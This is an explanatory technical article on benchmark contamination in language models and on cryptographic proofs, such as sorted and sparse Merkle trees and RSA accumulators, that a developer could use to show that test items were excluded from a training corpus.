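# Cryptographic proofs that benchmark items were excluded from a training corpus

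## Benchmark contamination and the cryptographic tools used to rule it out

Developers test language models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with known answers. A benchmark score should indicate how well a model will do on new questions, so developers must keep the test questions, called a held-out test set, out of the training data. Contamination is the presence of benchmark items, or close copies of them, in the training data. A contaminated model can recall an answer instead of working it out, and its score then overstates how well it will do on new questions.

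A developer who publishes a benchmark score usually states, or lets readers assume, that the test items were absent from the corpus, the text used to train the model. Outsiders have had to take this on trust. Cryptographic methods much older than language models can replace part of that trust with a proof. The developer publishes a short value that commits it to a particular corpus, then proves that given items are absent from that corpus while keeping it private. How much the proof shows depends on which data the developer committed to, and on whether that data was actually used to train the model that was scored.

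### How contamination inflates a score

One well-measured case, from November 2026, is a Baidu model whose release page, *ERNIE 5.5 Flash Base* (2026), puts its training corpus at 33.5 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). It is a base model, meaning that Baidu released it straight after pretraining, the first and largest phase of training, which teaches a model to continue whatever text it receives.

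Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, used this tendency to probe four public base models on 20 benchmarks. They gave each model a few solved examples and one test question, and disabled the settings that normally end the output after the answer. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base answered the question, then produced further questions from the same test set, in order, with their options and correct answers, none of which were in the prompt. One programming problem included the misspelling "examble" from the original.

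The researchers counted an item as leaked only if the question, its options or context, and the reference answer all matched the original, ignoring capitalization and spacing. By this measure, ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base leaked 85.4% of OpenBookQA (elementary science), 80.1% of GSM8K (school arithmetic) and nearly all of HumanEval (short programming problems). They then rescored all four models with every leaked item marked wrong.

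| Base model | HumanEval items leaked | Average score, 20 benchmarks | Average with leaked items marked wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.1% | 77.95 | 76.48 |
| Hy3-preview | 6.7% | 79.86 | 78.55 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 73.8% | 80.01 | 75.03 |
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 96.3% | 85.17 | 68.55 |

After rescoring, ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base drops from first place to last, losing 16.6 points. This loss is an upper bound on how much the detected leaks raised its score, because the rescoring also removes credit for leaked questions that the model could have solved unaided. Its HumanEval score falls from 100 to 3.66, which is implausibly low for a model with 280 billion parameters. Undetected leaks could still inflate the rescored results, since an item that the model never recited may have been in the corpus.

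In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) tested how many copies of a benchmark in the training data it takes to raise a model's score. They trained small models of 34 to 344 million parameters on web text mixed with 0 to 3,162 copies of the MATH test set, which contains 5,000 competition problems with solutions. With ten copies or fewer, the models scored about as badly as clean ones. At around a hundred copies, the scores jumped to the ceiling. The scores fell back to the uncontaminated level when the researchers reworded the problems, or kept the wording and changed the numbers, so the models had memorised the test without learning any mathematics from it.

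The figure of a hundred copies probably does not carry over to large models. In this experiment, a hundred copies made up about 2% of the largest model's training data, which is a very large amount of contamination, and further training on fresh text weakened the effect. However, the benefit from any given number of copies grew with model size. Even one copy brought almost every model's prediction error on the test set below the minimum that the researchers had estimated for unlimited training on clean text.

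### What developers report, and why outsiders cannot check it

Today, the evidence for exclusion comes from the developer, which typically searches the corpus for benchmark text, removes or counts the matches, and describes the search in its own technical report. The search usually looks for shared n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive tokens that appear in both a benchmark item and the corpus. *HRM-Text* (2026), a report on two small language models, describes a fairly thorough search. The developers checked the whole corpus for shared runs of 13 and of 20 tokens, grouped the benchmark questions by how much of their text matched, and compared scores across the groups. On DROP, a reading-comprehension benchmark, the larger model still scored 81.1 on the 5,904 questions in the strictly clean group, and the developers concluded that prior exposure was unlikely to explain their results.

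OpenAI and Meta made similar comparisons for GPT-4 and Llama 2 (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025, *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*). Developers can be candid in such reports. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (Al-Lawati, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) cites OpenAI's finding that over 90% of the examples in some benchmarks overlapped with GPT-3's training data. It also cites a figure of more than 16% of MMLU, a broad knowledge test, for Llama 2. Some benchmark authors also put a unique identifier, called a canary string, in every file so that developers can filter those files out. This filter misses copies of the questions that don't include the string.

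Filtering can fail even when nobody intends to cheat. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of a benchmark of 500 repair tasks drawn from public code repositories. OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview for up to 15 turns per task, varying its prompts to draw out memorized details. All three models reproduced the original human fix or verbatim details of the task description for some tasks. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark.

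An outsider who reads a report that found no contamination cannot tell whether the search covered the whole corpus, or whether anyone ran it. *Benchmark Contamination* (2026), a taxonomy of the problem, says that testing a machine learning system is more complicated than giving an ordinary exam because nobody can inspect what the system was trained on. Statistical tests on the finished model, like the probe of ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, can expose some contamination, but a negative result does not show that the corpus was clean.

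Publishing the corpus would largely settle whether it contains benchmark items, but few developers of leading models will do it. Reuel and colleagues list the reasons: the data cost a lot to collect, it contains trade secrets, publication could infringe copyright, and in some cases it would reveal that the developer knowingly trained on illegally collected material. The benchmark's owner may also want to keep the test set secret. An unpublished test set is much harder to leak, but Al-Lawati and colleagues point out that private test sets depend on a trusted third party to run the evaluation and make independent verification harder.

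A proof of exclusion involves three parties with different interests. The developer trains the model and provides the proof, the evaluator owns the benchmark, and the auditor checks the proof, ideally without seeing the corpus or the test questions.

### Hashes, commitments and proofs

A hash function turns a text of any length into a short string of fixed length, 256 bits for the widely used SHA-256. The same input always gives the same output, but even the smallest change to the input gives an unrelated output. For example, the SHA-256 hash of "hello" begins with 2cf24dba, and that of "Hello" begins with 185f8db3. Because a stray capital letter is enough to hide a copy, the developer and evaluator have to agree on a canonical form, a normalised version of each text (all lower case, single spaces and so on), and convert each text to it before hashing.

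There are more possible texts than hashes, so some pairs of different texts must share a hash. A hash function is *collision-resistant* if nobody can find such a pair in practice, and everything described below depends on this property. For SHA-256, a generic search would take around $2^{128}$ hash computations, which is far too many to carry out in practice.

A commitment is a short published value that fixes a larger body of data. It is *binding* if the developer cannot later open it to different data, and *hiding* if it reveals nothing about the data until the developer opens it. A plain hash is binding, because opening it two ways would require a collision, but it hides the data poorly, because anyone who can guess the text can hash the guess and compare. The items of a public benchmark are trivial to guess. The standard remedy is to hash the text $m$ together with a long random string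 $r$ and publish $H(r \,\|\, m)$, where $\|$ means joining two strings end to end.

A Merkle tree commits to many texts at once. Take a corpus of four documents, $d_1$ to $d_4$. Each is a leaf, one unit of the corpus as it enters the commitment. (In a real corpus a leaf might be a document, a chunk of one, or an n-gram.) The developer hashes each leaf to get $h_1, h_2, h_3, h_4$, then hashes the results in pairs until one value is left:

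$$h_{12} = H(h_1 \,\|\, h_2), \qquad h_{34} = H(h_3 \,\|\, h_4), \qquad \text{root} = H(h_{12} \,\|\, h_{34}).$$

The developer publishes only the root. To show later that $d_3$ is in the corpus, the developer provides an inclusion proof, which is evidence that an element is in a committed set. Here the proof consists of $d_3$ and two hashes, $h_4$ and $h_{12}$. The auditor computes $h_3 = H(d_3)$, then $h_{34}$ from $h_3$ and $h_4$, then a root from $h_{12}$ and $h_{34}$, and compares it with the published root. If the two roots match, $d_3$ was in the corpus, because passing this check with a different document in the same position would require finding a collision.

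Each doubling of the corpus adds only one hash to the proof. For a billion leaves, the developer sends 30 hashes, or 960 bytes with SHA-256. In *Merkle Trees Minimize Verifier Complexity in the ROM*, Christ, Korten and colleagues (2026) trace the construction to Ralph Merkle's 1979 thesis and prove that no commitment built from hash functions alone can do fundamentally better, because the auditor's work must grow with the logarithm of the number of leaves. Git, Bitcoin and the public logs of website certificates all use Merkle trees. Proving that an item is absent is harder. If the leaves are unordered, the developer can do so only by opening every one of them. An ordered tree avoids this, as do some accumulators, which are short commitments to a set that support short proofs about which elements it contains.

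The last tool is the zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The developer could prove, for instance, "I know a corpus with this published root, and none of its leaves equals this item", without opening any leaf. A false statement would pass the auditor's check only with negligible probability. These proofs are in everyday use for small statements; Google uses a hash-based system to let people prove their age without handing over their other details. The difficulty is that producing such a proof takes far more computation than checking the statement directly.

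### Four statements inside one claim

The exclusion claim is the statement that no benchmark item was in the data that produced a particular model. It sounds like a single fact about a database, but it breaks down into four statements:

1. No benchmark item matches a committed leaf under a stated matching rule.
2. The matching rule catches the copies that matter.
3. The commitment covers all the data that the developer used.
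4. The model with the published score is the one that the developer trained on that data.

A non-membership proof, evidence that an element is not in a committed set, establishes only statement 1. A developer whose committed corpus contains a matching leaf cannot produce a valid proof without breaking the underlying cryptography. But a dishonest developer can cheat much more easily on the other three statements, and an honest developer can get them wrong by accident.

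The audit of SWE-bench Verified shows how a matching rule can miss documents that help a model pass a benchmark's tests. One task involved Django, a framework for building websites, and its hidden tests required a parameter named `edit_only` that the task description did not call for. GPT-5.2's reasoning drew on Django's public release notes, which mention the parameter. A rule that compares the text of the task with the leaves of the corpus would not flag the release notes, and the non-membership proof would still be valid.

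A developer can also leave training data out of the commitment without anyone noticing. This undeclared data may be a whole second corpus, or just the data from a later phase of training that nobody thought to include. Qin and colleagues also tested Kimi-K3.1-Pro, an agentic model, for cases where it stated grading rules that appear only in a benchmark's hidden tests. An automatic judge found candidates on 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 of 63 for the model's predecessor. When asked to list its instructions for a task on four-part harmony, the model gave the four vocal ranges that the hidden test checks, although the task specifies none. The researchers see this as a sign of leakage after pretraining. If they are right, a commitment to the pretraining corpus alone would not have covered the leaked data.

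A Merkle root does not link a corpus to any model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). A developer could therefore commit to one corpus, prove that every benchmark item is absent from it, and then submit a model trained on different data for scoring.

### Earlier work on proving what a model was not trained on

Questions of coverage and model identity came up before anyone applied them to benchmarks. Chan, Bradley and Rajkumar (2023), in *Reclaiming the Digital Commons*, proposed a public trust that would license training data to AI companies in return for a share of their revenue. The scheme works only if licensees do not secretly add their own data, so the trust would have to verify that a developer had used the trust's data and no other dataset, and that the deployed model was the one the trust had checked.

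To rule out other datasets, Chan and colleagues turned to proof-of-learning, a method by Jia and colleagues in which the developer hands over copies of the model saved during training and the verifier re-runs some of the training between them. Chan and colleagues acknowledged that no known way of choosing which stretches to re-run had a formal security guarantee. For the deployed model, they suggested that the company renting out the computers compare a hash of the weights. They thought the trust could do little when a developer runs its own hardware and nobody else holds the weights.

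Reuel and colleagues later listed the verification of training data as an open problem. They noted that showing a dataset contains nothing objectionable does not show that a model is free of objectionable data, since the developer may have trained on a different dataset. The best candidate they could cite was a 2023 protocol by Choi and colleagues, which aims to prove that given weights resulted from training on given data. It requires the developer to disclose data, weights and code to the verifier, and it does not apply where the data is not fully known before training starts. Reuel and colleagues mention the reverse task, verifying that a dataset or sample was *not* used, only as a suggestion for future research.

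They also noted that the protocol can miss small additions of harmful data. This is the most important weakness for benchmarks, because test sets are tiny. The MATH test set has about 1.4 million tokens, so one copy in a corpus the size of Baidu's would be roughly one part in 24 million, and a hundred copies would be one part in 240,000.

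## Proving absence with sorted and sparse Merkle trees

Cryptography can prove one part of the exclusion claim, that no benchmark item matches a leaf of the committed corpus. The developer can do this with an ordinary Merkle tree by changing only how the leaves are arranged.

In an ordinary Merkle tree, the developer has to open every leaf to prove that a benchmark item is absent, because any unopened leaf might hold it. Buldas, Laud and Lipmaa (2002), in *Eliminating counterevidence with applications to accountable certificate management*, compare this to an unsorted list, which has to be searched in full to show that an entry is missing, even though pointing to an entry is enough to show that it is there. For a corpus of ten billion documents, the developer would have to hand over 320 GB of hashes.

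Some protocols for checking training runs use trees of this ordinary kind. *OVIG* (2026), for example, numbers the training examples and hashes each one together with its number. This suits an auditor who wants to re-run a particular training step and needs the examples that belong to it. It doesn't help with absence, because an example's content has no bearing on its place in the tree. (Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, answer exclusion queries from a signed transcript of the training run instead of an ordered tree.)

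### Sorted trees

The simplest remedy is to sort the leaves. The developer converts each document to canonical form, hashes it, drops repeats and puts the hashes in ascending order. Take eight documents whose hashes, shortened to two digits, are

$$04,\ 17,\ 29,\ 33,\ 58,\ 71,\ 86,\ 95.$$

These are the leaves $h_1$ to $h_8$, and the developer joins them in pairs up to the root as usual. The auditor now hashes a benchmark item and gets 40. If the item were in the corpus, its hash would have to lie between 33 and 58, so the developer shows that those two leaves are next to each other. The proof consists of the two leaves and their paths:

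- for 33, the hashes 29, $h_{12}$ and $h_{5678}$;
- for 58, the hashes 71, $h_{78}$ and $h_{1234}$.

From the first path, the auditor computes

$$h_{34} = H(29 \,\|\, 33), \qquad h_{1234} = H(h_{12} \,\|\, h_{34}), \qquad \text{root} = H(h_{1234} \,\|\, h_{5678}),$$

and from the second,

$$h_{56} = H(58 \,\|\, 71), \qquad h_{5678} = H(h_{56} \,\|\, h_{78}), \qquad \text{root} = H(h_{1234} \,\|\, h_{5678}).$$

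Both results must equal the published root. Here, each path produces the top hash used in the other, so the developer can omit $h_{1234}$ and $h_{5678}$ and send four hashes besides the two leaves.

The auditor still has to check that the leaves are adjacent, and can read their positions off the paths. If 0 means left and 1 means right, the path from the root to 33 is 011, which is binary for 3, and the path to 58 is 100, which is binary for 4. No leaf fits between positions 3 and 4, and 40 lies between 33 and 58, so 40 is not in the tree. For an item whose hash is below 04, the developer only needs to show that 04 is the first leaf, and for one whose hash is above 95, that 95 is the last. The proof exposes the hashes of a few real documents, which the auditor could compare with the hashes of guessed documents.

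The technique comes from managing website certificates, where browsers need to know that a certificate has *not* been revoked. Paul Kocher proposed a variant in 1998 that needs only one path, according to the 2023 blog post *Why you should probably never sort your Merkle tree's leaves*. Each leaf holds a pair such as (33, 58), meaning that 33 is in the set and nothing between 33 and 58 is.

### How the auditor knows that the tree is sorted

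Everything above assumes that the developer really did sort the leaves. Suppose that the item with hash 40 was in the corpus after all, in place of the document with hash 95, and that a dishonest developer built the tree in this order:

$$04,\ 17,\ 29,\ 33,\ 58,\ 71,\ 86,\ 40.$$

The leaves 33 and 58 are still fourth and fifth, so the absence proof for 40 passes every check. The developer can also prove that 40 is *present* by opening the eighth leaf. A developer who trained on the benchmark item can therefore use this attack and still show, if the auditor later asks, that the item came from the committed corpus.

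Buldas and colleagues pointed out this "unsorting" attack. They worried that a certification authority could give one person proof that a certificate was valid and another person proof that it was not, leaving a court unable to trust either. They call a scheme *undeniable* if nobody can produce both proofs for the same element and the same published value, even after choosing that value dishonestly. A sorted tree is safe only if the root was computed correctly. According to the 2023 blog post, this is acceptable for a blockchain, where many servers compute the root independently and vote on it. It is a much bigger problem for a training corpus, because the party under suspicion computes the root.

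Spot checks are not much help. If a developer moves 1,000 leaked items to the end of a tree of ten billion leaves and sorts them among themselves, only one pair of neighbours is out of order. An auditor who opens a million random neighbouring pairs has about a one in 10,000 chance of finding it.

The auditor could instead rebuild the whole tree from the leaf hashes, without needing the texts. This takes one fewer hash computation than there are leaves. Buldas and colleagues rejected the idea as impractical because every user of a certificate database would have to repeat the work for every check. If a corpus stays fixed after the commitment, one auditor can do the work once, and a single server would need hours at most for ten billion documents. The main drawback is reduced confidentiality, since the auditor ends up with a hash of every document and can test any guessed text against the entire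 corpus.

The developer can avoid this with a single zero-knowledge proof that every leaf under the published root is smaller than the next. But the proof has to cover all ten billion leaves and every hash that joins them, so producing it takes a great deal of computation. According to the blog post, such a proof isn't worth the trouble when other trees are secure without one.

Buldas and colleagues designed one of these trees. They store documents at the inner nodes as well as at the bottom, arranged as a search tree: everything to the left of a node is smaller than the node's own key, and everything to the right is larger. Each node's hash covers its key $K$ along with the hashes of its two children:

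$$S = H(S_{\text{left}} \,\|\, K \,\|\, S_{\text{right}}).$$

The original eight hashes could form a tree with 58 at the top. Its left child is 29, which has 17 on its left (with 04 below it) and 33 on its right. Its right child is 86, with 71 and 95 below. To look for 40, the auditor goes left at 58, right at 29 and right again at 33, where there is nothing. The developer sends the three keys, the hashes of the subtrees under 17 and 86, and a mark showing that 33 has no children. The auditor recomputes

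$$S_{33} = H(\text{nil} \,\|\, 33 \,\|\, \text{nil}), \qquad S_{29} = H(S_{17} \,\|\, 29 \,\|\, S_{33}), \qquad \text{root} = H(S_{29} \,\|\, 58 \,\|\, S_{86}),$$

and checks that each turn agrees with the comparison between 40 and the key.

The comparisons make the scheme undeniable. Suppose two contradictory proofs for 40 have the same root. Going down from the root, as long as both proofs show the same key and child hashes, comparing 40 with the key leads to the same child, so they cannot end in different places. If they differ at some step, two different inputs have produced the same hash, which means the cheater has found a collision. Proofs are longer in this scheme because each step includes a key as well as a hash. Buldas and colleagues show that compression can halve their length under ideal conditions, making them close in length to proofs from the sorted tree. The blog post describes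 a similar fix for trees with sorted leaves, in which each inner node also records the smallest and largest element below it.

A dishonest developer can put document 40 somewhere to the right of 58 in a search tree. No inclusion proof for it would pass, because the auditor would expect the path to go left at 58, so the document counts as undeclared data. Any later check on the training run should therefore require a valid inclusion proof for every example examined, because an auditor who only reads the stored data could accept an example that the tree does not properly contain.

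### Sparse Merkle trees

In a sparse Merkle tree, a document's hash determines its leaf, so the developer cannot choose where to put it. The tree has one leaf for every possible hash, which makes $2^{256}$ leaves for SHA-256. The bits of the hash give the path from the root to the leaf, with 0 for left and 1 for right. The leaves of documents in the corpus are filled, and every other leaf holds a fixed public value that means "empty".

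In a sparse Merkle tree, the developer proves that an item is absent by opening the leaf assigned to it and showing that the leaf is empty. The verifier checks only one path and doesn't need to check that the leaves are sorted. To prove the same item both present and absent, the developer would have to open one leaf to two different values, which would require a hash collision.

Nobody could store $2^{256}$ leaves, but almost all of them are empty, and empty subtrees of the same height are identical. Their hashes therefore need computing only once:

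$$e_0 = H(\text{empty}), \qquad e_1 = H(e_0 \,\|\, e_0), \qquad e_2 = H(e_1 \,\|\, e_1), \quad \ldots$$

The developer stores only the branches that lead to documents, and anyone can fill in the rest from this short list. Dahlberg, Pulls and Peeters (2016) fully defined such a tree in *Efficient Sparse Merkle Trees*. Their program generated a proof of presence or absence in under 4 milliseconds, using a cache smaller than the data structure it authenticated.

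The same trick shortens the proofs. Take a toy tree with four-bit hashes, and so 16 leaves, that contains three documents at the addresses 0010, 0111 and 1101. The benchmark item hashes to 1001. All four addresses that begin with 10 are empty, so the auditor can start from the known value $e_2$ for that quarter of the tree. The developer sends the hash of the quarter that begins with 11 and the hash of the half that begins with 0, and the auditor joins them:

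$$\text{root} = H\big(h_{0} \,\|\, H(e_2 \,\|\, h_{11})\big).$$

Two hashes are enough, although the leaf is four levels down. The saving is much larger in a full-size tree. *Optimizing sparse Merkle trees*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, notes that a naive proof takes 256 hashes. That is 8 KB per item. Hashes are spread evenly, so in a tree of ten billion documents only the top 34 levels or so are crowded. Below that, a random address nearly always lies in an empty subtree, so the developer needs to send only about 34 hashes, or 1.1 KB.

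A proof of presence doesn't shrink as much, because a filled leaf sits at the bottom of the tree and the auditor has to hash from there up to the root. The 2023 blog post recommends a Merkle trie, a similar structure that avoids this by moving a lone document to the top of its otherwise empty subtree. In a trie, an absence proof sometimes ends at a leaf that holds a different document with the same first bits.

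### Costs for a large corpus

Ten billion lies between $2^{33}$ and $2^{34}$, so a sorted tree of ten billion documents has a depth of 34. Two full paths of 32-byte hashes come to

$$2 \times 34 \times 32 = 2{,}176 \text{ bytes},$$

or about 2.2 KB per benchmark item, and 2.2 MB for a benchmark of 1,000 items.

These figures count many hashes twice. Half of all pairs of neighbouring leaves share a parent, and their paths coincide from there up, so 33 hashes serve both. In the worst case, when the neighbours lie on either side of the middle of the tree, like leaves 33 and 58 above, the proof needs 66 hashes. The average is 34, about the same as for a sparse tree. The 1,000 proofs also overlap near the root, and sending each shared hash only once brings the total below 1 MB.

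The auditor therefore computes fewer than 70,000 hashes, which takes a fraction of a second. The developer must hash the whole corpus, sort ten billion hashes and compute about ten billion more to build the tree. This takes little computation compared with training a large model on the same text. Smaller leaves hardly lengthen the proofs, but they can make the tree very large. If a leaf started at every token of a 33.5-trillion-token corpus, the depth would grow only from 34 to 45, but the leaf hashes alone would fill about a petabyte.

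A sorted tree is also harder to update as the corpus grows. Inserting a document at the front shifts every other leaf, so the developer has to rebuild the whole tree. In a sparse tree, the same addition changes only the hashes along a single path.

### The first test on training data

*PoT* (Proof of Training; Sun and Zhang, 2023) applied these proofs to machine learning in response to copyright disputes. In this scheme, a government agency first checks the training set and procedure and endorses a commitment to them. Copyright owners can then ask the developer to prove that a given item was or was not in the set.

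A year earlier, Eisenhofer, Riepel and colleagues (2022), in *Verifiable and Provably Secure Machine Unlearning*, had offered a narrower absence proof for records that a developer had trained on and then deleted. The developer shows that the record is on a committed list of deletions. A benchmark item that was never in the training data would not be on that list, so proving that it was excluded takes something more like PoT.

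Sun and Zhang tested their proofs on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, and committed to its 50,000 training images. They took the absent items from the CIFAR-10 test set, so the experiment amounts to a miniature exclusion claim. They tried three hash functions and measured the size of the proof and the time needed to verify it. For 1,000 queried images, the results were:

| Hash function | Output length | Hashes, all absent | Hashes, all present | Time, all absent | Time, all present |
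|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MD5 | 128 bits | 7,148 | 118,180 | 48 ms | 2,300 ms |
| SHA-1 | 160 bits | 6,995 | 150,122 | 45 ms | 6,000 ms |
| SHA-256 | 256 bits | 7,163 | 246,158 | 53 ms | 17,000 ms |

With SHA-256, the proof that 1,000 images were absent contained 7,163 hashes, or about 230 KB. The proof that 1,000 images were present contained 34 times as many hashes.

The reason is probably the one given above for sparse trees, since it fits the numbers closely. For images that are present, the proof grows with the length of the hash. It needs about 118, 150 and 246 hashes per image, in each case about ten fewer than the number of bits, because the paths run to the bottom of the tree and the 1,000 paths share about ten levels near the root. For absent images, the length of the hash makes almost no difference, because the paths stop at the first empty subtree. In a set of 50,000, that comes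 after about 16 levels, and sharing reduces the proof to about seven hashes per image. The number of hashes does not fully explain the times, which differ by a factor of 320.

This helps benchmarks, because an honest developer needs only the less demanding kind of proof. A corpus of ten billion documents is 200,000 times larger than CIFAR-10's training set, but an absence proof for a single item would be only about twice as long.

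Sun and Zhang report 100% accuracy for PoT, against 63.7% for the best membership inference attack, a method of guessing from a model's behaviour whether it was trained on a given item. The comparison overstates PoT's advantage, because the proof depends on the developer having committed to the right images, while the attack needs only the model. PoT also requires an exact match, so a test image with one altered pixel would count as absent.

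### Exclusion from a computed result

A more recent design, *CoSMeTIC* (Shahid, Ramanan and colleagues, 2026), uses sparse trees to show that someone's data did not enter a particular calculation. It is intended for clinical studies, whose participants may want to know whether a published result used their records. Each filled leaf holds one participant's processed data. Each inner node combines the values of its two children, for example by adding them, and the top of the tree holds the study's reported statistic. A zero-knowledge proof for each step up the tree shows that the organisers combined the values correctly, without revealing those values.

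Inclusion and exclusion proofs follow the same procedure. A worked example on Huntington's disease compares one person who was in the study with one who was not. The verifier computes each person's address and follows the path to the root. Both paths are valid, and the only difference is that the second person's leaf holds the public value for "empty".

The zero-knowledge steps take a lot of time and storage. For a test that compared two groups of 12 people, preparing the circuits and inputs for the proofs took about 48 minutes on a machine with 16 virtual processors, and the proving key was 13 GB. The method also works only for calculations that can combine values in any order, such as sums and maxima. Language models are trained on one batch of examples after another, and the order affects the result, so proving the training computation requires other methods.

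CoSMeTIC's leaf addresses also depend on secret random values, called salts, which stop outsiders from guessing a participant's data. In a benchmark exclusion proof, a developer who could choose the salts could cheat by committing to a test question under one salt, then computing its address with another and showing the auditor an empty leaf. Shahid and colleagues rely on a trusted database of health records to fix each person's salts in advance, but no such database exists for the documents in a training corpus.

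## Proving absence with RSA and pairing-based accumulators

Merkle tree proofs get longer as the corpus grows, and the proofs for a 1,000-item benchmark can total up to a megabyte. RSA and pairing-based accumulators use arithmetic instead of a tree, so their proofs have a fixed length and a single proof can cover a whole benchmark. But the developer has to do far more computation, and the scheme is secure only if the developer never learns certain secret numbers.

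### The RSA accumulator

To set up an RSA accumulator, someone multiplies two large secret primes and publishes the product $N$, typically 2,048 bits long, along with a random number $g$. All the arithmetic below is modulo $N$, so only the remainder after division by $N$ counts. The developer converts each document into a prime number, multiplies the primes to get $P$, and publishes

$$A = g^P \bmod N.$$

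This value is the commitment. It is 256 bytes long whatever the size of the corpus, and it does not depend on the order of the documents.

Li, Li and Xue (2007), in *Universal Accumulators with Efficient Nonmembership Proofs*, showed how to prove that an item is absent. If the item's prime $x$ is not among the primes in $P$, then $x$ and $P$ have no common factor, and Euclid's algorithm finds integers $a$ and $b$ such that $aP + bx = 1$. The developer sends $a$ and $B = g^b$, and the auditor checks that

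$$A^a \cdot B^x = g.$$

The equation holds because the left side equals $g^{aP + bx}$, which is $g^1$.

Suppose the corpus has three documents, with the primes 3, 5 and 7, so $P = 105$. A benchmark item has the prime 11. Since $2 \times 105 - 19 \times 11 = 1$, the developer sends $a = 2$ and $B = g^{-19}$, and the auditor finds that $A^2 \cdot B^{11} = g^{210 - 209} = g$.

For an item with the prime 7, which is in the corpus, this is impossible. Both $105a$ and $7b$ are multiples of 7, so they cannot add up to 1. A dishonest developer might still hope to find some $B$ that passes the check without knowing a suitable $b$. But $A$ is itself a seventh power, $(g^{15})^7$, so any $a$ and $B$ that satisfied $A^a \cdot B^7 = g$ would also satisfy

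$$(g^{15a} \cdot B)^7 = g.$$

The developer would then have found a seventh root of $g$. The *strong RSA assumption* is that nobody can find a root of any degree above 1 for a random $g$ modulo $N$ without knowing the factors of $N$. Li and colleagues prove their scheme secure under this assumption.

The same argument protects the auditor when the developer computed $A$ dishonestly. An inclusion proof for $x$ is $W = g^{P/x}$, and the auditor checks that $W^x = A$. A developer who had both an inclusion proof and an absence proof for the same $x$ could combine them to get a forbidden root of $g$, since $(W^a \cdot B)^x = A^a \cdot B^x = g$. The unsorting attack therefore has no equivalent here, and the scheme is undeniable in the same sense as a search tree. *Batching, Aggregation, and Zero-Knowledge Proofs in Bilinear Accumulators* (Srinivasan, Karantaidou and colleagues, 2022) calls this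 property strong soundness.

As with search trees, later checks on the training run must still require inclusion proofs. Otherwise a developer could publish $A = g$, which commits to an empty corpus, and prove any item absent from it.

### Turning documents into primes

The scheme can accept false proofs if it assigns documents numbers that are not prime. With the corpus above, a document with the number 15 would have a valid inclusion proof, because $(g^7)^{15} = A$, although nobody added it. *Vulnerability of a Non-Membership Proof Scheme* describes attacks on Li and colleagues' method that produce false proofs of both presence and absence when the prover keeps the number secret. An auditor who knows the benchmark item can check that its number is prime.

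The usual way to get a prime is to hash the document, then keep hashing the result until it is prime. About one in 177 numbers of 256 bits is prime. Srinivasan and colleagues measured 640 to 894 microseconds per item, depending on how thoroughly they tested for primality. At 640 microseconds, ten billion documents would take one processor core 74 days, although any number of cores can share the work.

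The auditor has to repeat the hashing for each item from the start and accept only the first prime it produces. It would save time if the developer stated how many rounds an item needs, but the developer could then commit to a leaked item under the first prime in its chain of hashes and give the auditor the second, which is absent from $P$.

### One proof for a whole benchmark

Boneh, Bünz and Fisch showed how to prove many absences at once. The developer multiplies the primes of all the benchmark items to get $Q$. If none of them is in the corpus, $P$ and $Q$ have no common factor, so there are integers with $aP + bQ = 1$, and the proof works as before with $Q$ in place of $x$. For items with the primes 11 and 13, $Q = 143$ and

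$$-64 \times 105 + 47 \times 143 = 1.$$

One leaked item makes the whole batch fail. The greatest common divisor of $P$ and $Q$ is then the product of the leaked items' primes, so an honest developer can identify those items and prove that the rest are absent.

This proof can be long because the integer $a$ can be as long as $Q$, which has 256,000 bits (32 KB) for a benchmark of 1,000 items. The developer can instead send the value $V = A^a$, which is 256 bytes long. $V$ alone would prove nothing, because a cheat could choose any $B$ and set $V = g / B^Q$. The developer therefore adds a short proof of knowing an exponent that turns $A$ into $V$.

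The auditor would also have to raise $B$ to the very long power $Q$. Boneh and colleagues avoid this by adapting a protocol by Wesolowski:

1. The developer computes $C = B^Q$ and sends it to the auditor.
2. The auditor picks a large random prime $\ell$.
3. The developer divides $Q$ by $\ell$, getting a quotient $q$ and a remainder $r$, and sends $D = B^q$.
4. The auditor works out $r$ independently and checks that $D^\ell \cdot B^r = C$.

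Both exponents in the last step are short. In the talk *Accumulators for blockchains*, Bünz puts the verifier's saving at a factor of about 5,000.

With these additions, the proof is 1,312 bytes in Srinivasan and colleagues' implementation, for any number of items. In their tests, the auditor's work on a batch of 2,048 absent items took 2.87 seconds without the shortcut and 1.34 seconds with it. Hashing the items to primes took 1.31 of those 1.34 seconds.

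The auditor has to choose $\ell$ after seeing $C$, so the two parties have to exchange messages. To make a proof that anyone can check later, the developer instead derives $\ell$ from a hash of the earlier messages, a standard technique called the Fiat–Shamir transform. Schul-Ganz and Segev's *Accumulators in (and Beyond) Generic Groups* proves that if a scheme uses only the basic group operations and no interaction, the work of checking a batch of inclusion proofs must grow in proportion to the size of the batch.

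### Computing cost for a large corpus

For ten billion documents with 256-bit primes, $P$ has about 2.56 trillion bits and takes up 320 GB. The standard way to compute $g^P$ needs one modular squaring per bit, and each squaring uses the result of the previous one. Rivest (2019), in *LCS35 Time-Lock Crypto Puzzle*, gives repeated squaring as an example of a computation that parallel machines cannot speed up.

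Rivest's puzzle also shows how long the squarings would take. Published in 1999, it required about 80 trillion squarings, with a modulus about as long as the one assumed here. According to MIT CSAIL's *Time-Lock Crypto Puzzle, and Time Capsule of Innovations*, the programmer Bernard Fabrot solved it in three and a half years. That is about 720,000 squarings per second. MIT CSAIL's *Programmers solve MIT's 20-year-old cryptographic puzzle* reports that a second team, using a reprogrammable chip called an FPGA, was on track to finish in two months. Its rate was about 15 million squarings per second.

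The corpus needs 3.2% as many squarings as the puzzle, so computing $A$ would take about 41 days at Fabrot's speed and about two days on the FPGA. Srinivasan and colleagues' desktop machine took about 50 seconds to commit to 131,072 items, excluding the time spent hashing to primes. At that rate, ten billion items would take about 45 days.

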